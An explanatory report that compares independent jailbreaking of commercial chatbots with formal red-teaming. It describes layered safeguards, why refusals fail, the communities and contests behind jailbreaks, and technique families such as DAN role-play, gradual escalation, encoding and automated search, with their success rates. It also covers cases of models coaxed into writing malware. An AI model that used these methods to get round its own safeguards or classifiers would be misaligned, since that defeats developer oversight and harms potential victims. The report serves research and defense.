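# Jailbreaking commercial language models: independent testing compared with formal red-teaming

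## What is a jailbreak, and what is red-teaming?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets past its safeguards and produces something its developer meant it to refuse. Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and are then trained further to be useful assistants. Their developers want them to help with nearly everything but refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, malware or planning violence. Users began finding ways around the refusals as soon as ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and shared them on social media.

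Developers look for jailbreaks too. They attack their own models before release and hire others to do the same, which is called red-teaming. Independent testers look for the same kind of flaw without a contract or invitation, usually through the text box every customer uses. The two groups differ in what they can see, what they may publish and what happens to them if the developer objects.

### The path of a forbidden request

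Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that Claude Fable 5, a model it released publicly in June 2026, should always block.

The first obstacle is safety training. The developer trains the model on ratings from people and other AI systems until refusal is its most likely reply to a request of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, also describes training against attacks generated by other AI models. A jailbreak has to put the request in a form for which training did not make refusal the likely reply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the company tested the model alone,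 without its other safeguards. The comparison favors Astra because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. It can set a role, supply facts or add rules. Anthropic has used it as a patch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did, and the company dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai site while it worked on a fix in training. The weakness of this layer is that the model receives the instructions as text, in the same stream as the user's messages, so a jailbreak has to get the model to follow the user's text instead.

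Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes this arrangement for certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first picks out conversations on sensitive topics, then a slower model trained to reason about the company's rules determines whether to block the response. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the main model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer when that activity resembles the pattern that precedes harmful output.

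A jailbreak therefore also has to get past the classifier. A prompt that gets the model to comply may still be plainly about ransomware, and working ransomware is recognizable in the output however oddly the request was worded. The attacker has to disguise the request so that the classifier misses it but the model can still decode it, and may need the model to disguise its answer too.

Classifiers can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, a user who gets past a block may receive nothing dangerous.

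The last layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold goes to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, and the company may then restrict, suspend or ban it. A single clever prompt can't defeat this layer, because the attacker has to keep a whole pattern of activity from standing out. For serious harm, that pattern may be long. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer than about persistence.

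Besides all of these layers, companies also control who gets access. Anthropic offers the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, but only to vetted partners, and OpenAI runs similar programs for security and biology researchers. The wording of a prompt alone cannot get anyone through an identity check, although OpenAI's planning allows for attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

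### What counts as a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, it matters which of these layers were switched on, and the companies' definitions differ on this point. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around refusal training. Anthropic defines them as unusual prompts that get around safeguards in general. This report uses the broader definition and counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if it works. People can still disagree about whether a bypass qualifies. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that a bypass of Fable 5 claimed shortly after its launch was a real jailbreak.

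Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI's definition of a universal jailbreak also requires that the attacker not have to redesign it for each request. Anthropic separately identifies minor jailbreaks, which get only as far as the safety margin or slightly beyond it.

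A universal jailbreak must work across a range of questions, and whoever designs the test decides how wide that range is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the type of classifier that Anthropic uses, tests attacks on eight forbidden questions. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack had drawn answers to all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, but it would still hold if an attack had drawn such answers to seven of the eight, which would be enough for many attackers. A model with no known universal jailbreak may therefore still give out a fair amount of forbidden information.

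People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has argued for keeping them apart. A prompt injection plants instructions that the model wrongly treats as coming from someone with more authority. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the model processes for the user, such as a web page or an email. For example, some job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to make screening software rate them highly. The user in that case is the recruiter, who is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The categories overlap when a user overrides the developer's instructions to get forbidden content.

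Many people would also call extracting a system prompt a jailbreak. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. This information was confidential but hardly dangerous. Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, treats such extraction as out of scope for its cybersecurity safeguards.

An ordinary software vulnerability is a mistake in code that an engineer can usually find and fix. A jailbreak exploits behavior that comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, so there is no faulty line to correct, and blocking one wording may leave a close variant working. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks. A single incident can involve both, since a user may jailbreak a model to have it look for vulnerabilities in someone else's software.

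Anyone who can download a model's weights can also edit them to stop the model from refusing, with no special prompt needed. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through its maker's website or programming interface cannot do this.

### Why trained refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley, gave an early and influential explanation of jailbreaks, tracing them to two features of the way developers train chatbots.

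They called one of them competing objectives. Training pushes a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. The paper's running example is a mild question about which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, refused to answer. When the researchers also asked it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, it listed the tools. That added request is harmless in itself, so training favors complying with it. After such an opening, a refusal would be very unlikely in the ordinary text from which the model first learned.

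To test whether the phrase caused the jailbreaks, the researchers replaced it with a plain greeting. GPT-4 had complied with seven of 32 harmful prompts (22 percent) with the phrase, and complied with two (6 percent) with the greeting. These numbers are small, and the technique failed every time on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when the researchers put it into a standard computer encoding. General training had evidently taught the model to handle the encoding, while its safety training probably contained no encoded requests to refuse. Results from two other models support this explanation, because the weakness appeared along with the ability to decode. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo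 resisted mostly because it could not decode the prompts, and 91 percent of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could decode them, and it complied with 34 percent of the harmful prompts.

Simple tricks like these worked on a minority of prompts, but combinations did much better. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 prompts. The strongest single combination got GPT-4 to comply with 94 percent of them. For every prompt, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. The prompts were hard targets because they came from the developers' own red-teaming and had informed the models' safety training. On 317 new prompts, at least one of the three best methods worked 96 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 99 percent against Claude.

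The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy. They also had no access to the companies' training data, so the two causes remain hypotheses that fit the models' behavior well.

The paper concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because scaling leaves the conflict between objectives in place and adds new abilities for safety training to cover. It argued instead for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot decode an encoded message will let it through.

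Input and output filters existed in 2023, but developers have since made them much stronger, in response to jailbreaks generally rather than to this one paper. Constitutional Classifiers appeared in 2025. The January 2026 version used one-fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier it was compared with, and refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. Willison (2026) specifically mentioned these classifiers when he wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a well-known family of universal attacks published in 2023. OpenAI's classifiers for internal activity come even closer to matching the main model's ability to decode requests. They draw on the model's processing of a request, so a disguise that the model can decode is less likely to hide the request from them.

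OpenAI now also uses automated attackers in training to widen the range of prompts that its models learn to refuse, which is directly relevant to mismatched generalization. To test whether the models also refuse unfamiliar attacks, it had an attacker not used in training write half of its fixed set of test prompts. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any system built on deep learning.

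### Where the two words come from

The term "jailbreak" was used for phones before it was used for AI. It may have first meant breaking out of a "jail", a walled-off part of a Unix system, and it caught on after the iPhone appeared in 2007. Owners altered the phone's software to install programs that Apple had not approved. Apple released updates that closed the security holes they used, and owners looked for new ones. Players did much the same with game consoles. Jailbreaking a chatbot also means getting around the maker's limits, but the user does this by typing text into a system on the company's computers, which leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas a phone's owner changes the software on their own device.

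The term "red team" is older than "jailbreak." In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for a group that attacks an organization at its request and reports back so that it can improve its defenses. The organization's permission makes the attack legal. Red teams follow rules of engagement that specify what they may target, and testers who break into buildings often carry a letter of authorization in case a guard catches them.

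Writers on AI use "red-teaming" more loosely than the term's original meaning allows. Wei and colleagues used it in the old sense, for developers' own search for weaknesses, and OpenAI does the same when it credits four private red-teaming organizations with testing Astra. But OpenAI also writes of "automated red-teaming", in which the attacker is an AI model. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "expert safety researchers continue to red-team" Fable 5, but did not say who, if anyone, had engaged them. People who attack public chatbots uninvited also commonly call their work red-teaming.

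This report keeps the older meaning of red-teaming because permission matters so much. Formal red-teaming means adversarial testing that a developer runs, commissions or agrees to, with a set scope. It includes bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within stated limits. An independent tester tests a deployed model without being employed or commissioned by its developer.

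## Who jailbreaks commercial chatbots, and why?

Jailbreakers range from people annoyed at a refusal to people who advertise hacking tools. They are easier to tell apart by their motives and what they do with a successful jailbreak than by the prompts they type. A curious user reads the answer and probably has no further use for it. Hobbyists post their jailbreaks for other hobbyists to admire and build on. Academics want to know why an attack worked and write papers about it. Security firms publish reports that also advertise their expertise, and journalists write stories. Criminals use what the model produces or sell access to the jailbroken model. People move between these groups, and some who started with contests now jailbreak models for a living.

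### Ordinary users

A British survey gives some idea of how common jailbreaking is. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) started with 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36 percent used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers invited those people to a longer survey in June and July 2024. After removing people who rushed or failed a quality check, they had 906 respondents.

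The survey described jailbreaking rather than naming it, because people may do it without knowing the word. Respondents said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and then whether they had ever tried to get the refused output anyway. Of the 906 respondents, 231 had tried, about half of them once and the rest several times. That is a quarter of all respondents and 28 percent of those who answered, and the paper uses both figures. Most respondents had never met a refusal. Among the roughly 350 who had, about two in three tried to get around it. If the 906 are typical of weekly users, about 9 percent of all UK adults had tried by mid-2024.

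The survey did not ask whether they succeeded, so it measures attempts, although the paper sometimes describes them as people who "jailbroke" their chatbots. Even rewording a harmless question after a mistaken refusal would count as an attempt, and at least one respondent seems to have done this, explaining that the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book and had trouble with a gory scene. Some respondents may also have confused a refusal with an inability, since 25 people wrote that the chatbot had told them it could not do the task or give the reply.

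Respondents could give more than one reason. Of the 231, 129 chose exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 chose fun and 120 chose getting particular information. The only other option was to write in a reason. Someone who wanted malware could truthfully have chosen "to obtain desired information", and might not have admitted to more even in an anonymous survey, so the answers can't show how many respondents meant harm.

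About a third of the men had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, compared with a sixth of the women. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But when the researchers put such traits into a single statistical model, none of them predicted who had tried.

Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most jailbreaking. It probably would, but so much exploration makes real attacks harder to detect. A developer that monitors accounts for signs of attack has to distinguish the dangerous users from a very large number of people who are playing or just want an answer to an innocent question.

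### The early hobbyists

Far fewer people do this regularly. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. The researchers first approached people who were demonstrating or discussing jailbreaks online, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, and stopped once new interviews added little. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on companies' professional red teams. Nearly all were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

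The interviewees did not agree on a name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and two jailbreaking, while others preferred scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers called it "red teaming in the wild", although much of the testing they describe had no client and no set scope.

Most of the 28 interviewees did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax. He got a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, and he liked that better. A third described falling into a trance of trial and error and losing an hour or two to something he had not planned to try. Several treated it as a game of getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, say, or recommend cannibalism, or explain how to raise the dead. Players in such a game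 want the recipe as proof that they succeeded and don't need to use it. One interviewee set such challenges for his friends and family.

Many interviewees also feared what might happen if nobody attacked the models in public, and one wanted people to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control. Others wanted attention or work. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post of ChatGPT rewriting the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Another said he wanted somebody to hire him to jailbreak models, an answer he called banal.

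The paper avoids exact counts for these motives. It uses "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for seven to 13, so it can show which motives existed but only roughly how common each was, and only among these 28 people.

Community was important to the jailbreakers interviewed. One thought the scene consisted of at most a dozen active people on Twitter, who shared ideas in group chats and built on them as improv comedians do. Others used Reddit, Discord or Slack, and TikTok also came up as a place to find attacks. Interviewees were careful about credit. One who had published a collection of jailbreaks made a point of telling the researchers that most of the examples were other people's. He was also the only interviewee who recalled being criticized for publishing, by someone who thought he was turning jailbreaking into a new craze.

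Professional red teams learned from the hobbyists. One professional recalled that their team began with a framework from academic research but started over when it had to test models that produced text instead of numbers. It then did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing" for the previous six months. Professionals from different companies also had their own invitation-only Slack group.

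The interviewees most often described the models as fortresses, with walls to get around and guards to slip past. Some talked instead of demons and spells. One of them said the magic talk was useful as well as fun, because it reminded him that he was playing with things he didn't understand. Another spoke of subjugating the models, then asked the researchers not to single him out as the person who said it.

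In the later journal version, Inie and colleagues (2025) define the activity as non-malicious. All 28 interviewees fit that description as far as the researchers could tell. But people planning crimes are unlikely to agree to a recorded video call about their methods, so the sample can't show how many jailbreakers are malicious. The researchers were also close to the people they studied and invited one interviewee to help analyze the interviews.

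### Pliny the Liberator

One of the best-known hobbyists goes by the name Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter, after the Roman naturalist. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it on X by 2:29 p.m.

VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him by direct message and let him keep his pseudonym. He said he had started about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. The article also dates his Discord group to May 2023, a year before the GPT-4o jailbreak, so one of the two dates must be wrong. When explaining his motives, he first said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He said that beating a company with far more money and researchers felt like a personal victory and like freeing the AI.

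He also had political reasons. He hoped that jailbreaks would convince people that guardrails are mostly futile, and thought that removing them would serve freedom of information and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Yet he also called public jailbreaking a service to the companies, because it helps them find and patch dangerous flaws. These aims conflict, since it is hard to see why someone who thinks guardrails are futile and should be removed would help repair them. A company can still use his reports as free testing without sharing his hopes, and he said that the developers who had contacted him were "quite impressed". They had warned him but never banned him.

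His Discord group, BASI PROMPT1NG, began with a handful of Twitter friends who dared each other to extract the hidden instructions of customized chatbots. He said its purpose was to teach people to jailbreak, advance research, and ultimately bring about a benevolent superintelligence. VentureBeat found that some members had shared AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift drinking, which the image generator's rules on public figures should have prevented. When the interviewer raised the ethics of this, Pliny asked who is responsible if someone requests "a pop star drinking" and the result looks like Swift.

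According to SecurityWeek, Pliny was behind the claimed bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026 that Anthropic refused to call a jailbreak. He has also taken part in Anthropic's own jailbreak challenge. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he encountered a bug in the challenge's interface and later pressed for the release of the data that participants had produced. HackAPrompt, which runs jailbreaking contests, has a track named after him and has published every submission to it.

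### Prizes, contracts and jobs

Most jailbreaking is unpaid and at best brings attention. Pliny told VentureBeat that he lived on contract work, including some red-teaming. Contests offer one way into paid work for people without his following.

HackAPrompt uses Valen Tagliabue as an example to advertise the career. He has a background in psychology, started in 2023 and won more than $5,000 in HackAPrompt's first contest, which he came first in. He also co-wrote the resulting paper, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023). He later won more than $23,000 in a contest to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to HackAPrompt, he was the first to beat all eight levels of that contest, and he now tests models full time for leading AI companies. His background fits what Inie and colleagues noticed in the first weeks of ChatGPT, when people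 could suddenly hack a computer system using only ordinary language and some interviewees used persuasion on it.

Few people do as well as Tagliabue. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes that contest, which ran for a week in February 2025. Each level required participants to get Claude to answer a forbidden question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single universal jailbreak. By HackerOne's count, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams split $55,000, while most participants got practice but no money. The prize money averaged about $160 per participant, for what must in some cases have been days of work.

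Joey Melo followed a similar path, although he was already a professional hacker when he began. In March 2025 he won a contest run by Pangea, an AI security company, in which players had to trick a chatbot into revealing secret phrases. Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* puts the prize money at $10,000 and the field at more than 1,000 players, of whom only 86 reached the last room. Pangea then hired him to attack AI models, according to IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025). He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike, a much larger security company that later bought Pangea. He told SecurityWeek that his interest went back to the shooting game Counter-Strike, whose files he edited as a child to rename the computer-controlled players and change their speed.

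Contests and jobs like these make it harder to separate independent testers from red teams. Anthropic set the rules and asked people to attack its classifiers, so Tagliabue's success there belongs to formal red-teaming, even though he wasn't on the company's staff. The same person might also attack a different model independently, without permission.

### Researchers, security firms and the press

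Academics use working jailbreaks mainly as evidence. Wei and colleagues used theirs to argue for an explanation of why safety training fails, and Schulhoff and colleagues used a contest to collect data. Organizers of other contests have tried to make hobbyists' instinctive methods more systematic. In one challenge at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, judges evaluated the flaws that competitors reported in OLMo, a model less advanced than GPT-4. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the winner describes starting with an attempt to jailbreak the model, as they would with any new one.

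Security firms have a commercial reason to jailbreak chatbots. A researcher at Cato Networks, which sells network security, had never written malware but got ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to produce software that steals passwords saved in the Chrome browser. Security MEA's *Cato Networks Discovers New LLM Jailbreak Technique* explains that the researcher did this by drawing the chatbots into an elaborate fiction. Cato Networks (2025) stresses that the team worked under controlled conditions. The finding was useful to anyone worried about amateurs writing malware, but it also helped promote the company's first annual threat report, and such a firm has much more reason to publicize attacks that work than those that fail.

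Journalists mostly spread jailbreaks that other people have found, which can matter as much as finding them. VentureBeat printed Pliny's GPT-4o prompt in full and told readers that it had worked when copied and pasted, until OpenAI patched it. Pliny said in the same article that, to his knowledge, no company had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks, and that retrying a few times or changing a couple of words usually got them working again. If he was right, VentureBeat's readers could probably have done the same with the printed prompt.

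### Trim

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), from Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking user of a cybercrime forum who goes by Trim. In March 2026, Trim introduced himself there with a tutorial on getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. He claimed that his income depended on these methods and that one of them worked nine times out of ten. He also told readers where to buy black-market access to Claude for $4. He asked for no money, saying that he was new and wanted to earn the forum's trust. Another user replied in detail to confirm that the methods worked.

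On June 21 Trim came back with a product called AI Pentest Checker. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, an attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The tool combined 14 ordinary scanning programs with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the most serious weaknesses, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, wrote reports on how to exploit them. He promised a full assessment of a website in under ten minutes.

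There is little evidence that Trim sold access to the tool, though *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes him as selling a commercial platform. (Mascellino dates the tutorial to March 31, while Maor dates it to March 13.) Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money from the tool. Maor names no paying customer or victim, and his account of what the tool could do relies largely on Trim's own advertising.

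Maor is most alarmed by Trim's statement that he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Fable 5, because the prompt could show attackers exactly which rules to get around. This worry seems overstated, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and they are only one of Fable 5's safeguards. Trim's tool ran on the weaker Opus 4.8, so it isn't evidence that he jailbroke Fable 5.

Others had tried this kind of business before Trim. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes earlier research in which Cato concluded that several "uncensored" AI tools on hacker forums probably ran on commercial models from Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral.

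Respectable people also do much of what Trim did. Cato's own researcher had jailbroken chatbots to get malware. Pliny's Discord group teaches jailbreaking, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed shared their methods to win their peers' respect. Even the product could have had honest uses, because companies regularly pay people to scan their websites for weaknesses. A scan without the site owner's agreement, however, may be the first step of a break-in.

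A chatbot has little evidence of who is jailbreaking it or why. A request to find vulnerabilities in a website can be worded the same way whether or not the owner has agreed, and someone without permission can simply claim to have it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who owns the target and where the results go. Cato tested in a controlled setting and published a warning, whereas Trim offered his methods and his tool to an audience of criminals.

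Developers can instead try to learn more about the user, as they do in their programs for vetted researchers. They often know much less about ordinary users, and a $4 key from a reseller on Telegram gives Anthropic almost no information about the person using it.

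## How do independent testers find a jailbreak and check that it worked?

Independent testers work mostly by trial and error. They type a prompt, read the reply, change something and try again. Getting past a refusal may take only minutes. It takes longer to find out whether the answer is any good and how often the prompt works, and many testers have skipped these checks, including some who publish success rates.

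### From a goal to a working prompt

The tester first needs a goal, something the model should refuse to do. One hobbyist told Inie and colleagues that he was "full of ideas" as soon as somebody gave him an actual goal. Researchers tend to take their goals from the developers' rules. For *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) read the usage policies of four chatbot providers and chose four kinds of content that all four banned: illegal, harmful and adult material, and violations of privacy.

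Published rules are only a rough guide to what a model refuses. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning, but its chatbots answered the researchers' campaigning questions. A careful tester therefore first asks the question without a jailbreak, because a jailbreak is only needed if the model refuses.

Most of the hobbyists estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it. Refusals can be useful to them. When Deng and colleagues failed to jailbreak GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the reply named the exact policy they had broken, whereas Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat only replied that they couldn't help. The researchers learned more about those two by timing the replies. The delays suggested that a filter was checking each answer as the chatbot produced it, but was not checking the question. A tester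 who knows whether the model or the filter stopped a request knows which one to work on.

After a refusal, testers reword the request, ask for another reply to the same prompt, or open a new conversation so that earlier messages no longer influence the model. One interviewee had learned the value of a fresh start from writing stories with a model. Once werewolves appeared in the plot, the only way he could get rid of them was to delete text until they were gone. Some testers ask the model what wording would have worked better.

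Few of the hobbyists kept proper records. They had notes, screenshots and long documents in no particular order, and many thought they should do better. This makes it hard to judge later how reliable a jailbreak is, because people post the attempt that worked and rarely count the ones that failed. Testers stop when the output is good enough for their purpose, and a security report requires much more than a funny screenshot.

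### Four families of techniques

Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' methods into 12 strategies. Most of these, and most later inventions, fit into four broad families.

The first is role and framing, where the user gives the model a character to play or a fictional setting in which the forbidden answer would seem appropriate. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona that supposedly had no rules. Copies were circulating by January 2023. Two years later, the Cato Networks researcher used the same family of techniques to get chatbots to write malware inside an elaborate story.

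Gradual escalation spreads the request over several messages. The user starts with something harmless and asks for a little more each time, so no single step looks like a big change. One interviewee liked to start by asking how to get more paperclips, which produced sensible advice about building a factory. He then kept raising the number. The model usually didn't explain how to turn all matter on Earth into paperclips until he asked outright.

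Testers can disguise the wording of a request with translation, code, ciphers or odd formatting. These methods rely on a model being able to read forms of text that its safety training didn't cover, a gap that Wei and colleagues described.

In automated search, a program generates prompts, sends them to the target model, scores the replies and uses the scores to generate better prompts. Testers usually need programming skills and a budget for this, but they can try the other three families by patiently typing prompts by hand. Many jailbreaks combine families, and an automated search may well produce a role-play that a hobbyist could have written.

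### How well shared prompts worked

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest early study of jailbreaks shared online, *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, mostly Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, largely based on labels that users had attached.

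They also reported 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts with similar text, not groups of people. More than 90 percent of these clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one, and just 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The most active of those 28 shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers in 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard.

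A prompt usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The users who wrote it had asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection.

To see how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues combined five from each of the 11 largest clusters with 390 forbidden questions and asked each combination five times. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5 percent of the time. But it also answered 41.0 percent of the time when they asked the same questions without a jailbreak, so jailbreaking accounts for less than half of the 68.5 percent.

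The effect depended heavily on the topic. The jailbreaks raised the rate from 5 to 52 percent for questions about illegal activity, but lowered it from 97 to 90 percent for political lobbying. The drop occurred because some of the prompts led to refusals. In one case, GPT-3.5 was playing a character invented for sexual content and declined to write campaign emails on the grounds that this was not its purpose.

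People had written the best prompts for ChatGPT, but they also worked at least 91 percent of the time on average on four models from other developers. But the average success rate of the prompts from the large clusters fell to 10.3 percent after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question was inside one of the old prompts, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognize the prompts themselves. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 percent, which fits Pliny's claim that changing a few words usually made his patched jailbreaks work again.

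Deng and colleagues found much lower success rates in the same year. They collected 85 shared prompts and tried each with 20 questions, ten times over, on four chatbots. The prompts worked 21.12 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13 percent on GPT-4, but only 0.40 percent on Bard and 0.63 percent on Bing Chat, even though the researchers had replaced any mention of ChatGPT with the name of the chatbot being tested.

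The two studies' results for GPT-3.5 differ so much partly because they asked different questions. Deng and colleagues kept to topics that every provider banned, while Shen and colleagues included legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 gave freely. Shen and colleagues also took prompts from the largest clusters, and people had probably copied those prompts because they worked.

Deng and colleagues' design implies 4,250 tries per chatbot in each category, but their counts and percentages fit a total of 1,700. If the larger number is right, the success rate for GPT-3.5 would be about 8 percent instead of 21. Either way, GPT-3.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Bard or Bing Chat.

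A later test covered finished products, including any filters their makers had added. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* describes manual attacks on 17 popular services, with results as of November 10, 2024. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The testers jailbroke all 17 services but did not name them. For each of eight goals, they used eight techniques, with five prompts per technique and five tries per prompt, and they read the replies themselves.

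For the five goals that involved harmful content, single-message techniques worked 20.7 to 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 to 54.6 percent for techniques that used several messages. DAN's success rate had fallen to between 7.5 and 9.2 percent. Unit 42 concluded that longer conversations generally work better, but warned that it had tested six single-message techniques and only the two conversational ones it already considered most effective. That warning deserves more weight than it got, because the weak single-message techniques lowered their group's average. Storytelling, in a single message, worked 52.1 to 73.9 percent of the time and role-play 48.5 to 69.9 percent, both higher than the two conversational techniques, which averaged about 45 percent.

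### Letting a machine search

Deng and colleagues then trained a language model on existing jailbreaks to write new ones, rewarding it for those that succeeded. Its prompts worked 21.58 percent of the time across the chatbots they tested, compared with 7.33 percent for prompts people had shared. Its success rate was 14.51 percent on Bard and 13.63 percent on Bing Chat.

Early in training, the target may refuse every attempt. Every attempt then scores zero, so the attacking model can't learn which came closest. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, dealt with this by making a version of the target that rarely refused and training the attacking model on it first. They then restored the refusals in stages until the attacking model faced the original target.

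They tested this on two models whose weights anyone can download, Google's gemma-4-31b-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using requests about drugs, explosives and chemical weapons. An answer counted as a success only if it met every requirement of a detailed rubric; not refusing wasn't enough. When they trained a separate attacker for each request, the average success rate on a single try ranged from under 1 percent to 61 percent, and some training runs against the Google model never succeeded. They also trained one attacker on eight requests and tried it on 39 others. It succeeded 44 percent of the time against Google's model and 54 percent against OpenAI's. An earlier method did better on this test, with 60 and 63 percent.

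Outsiders can't apply this method directly to ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires editing the target's weights to weaken its refusals, and they don't have access to those weights. Searches that use only the target's replies don't need that access. Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the strongest such search known against Anthropic's deployed classifiers in May 2026.

### Is the answer any good?

Researchers who run thousands of attacks can't read every reply, so they often use software to grade them. The crudest method searches each reply for typical refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful attack.

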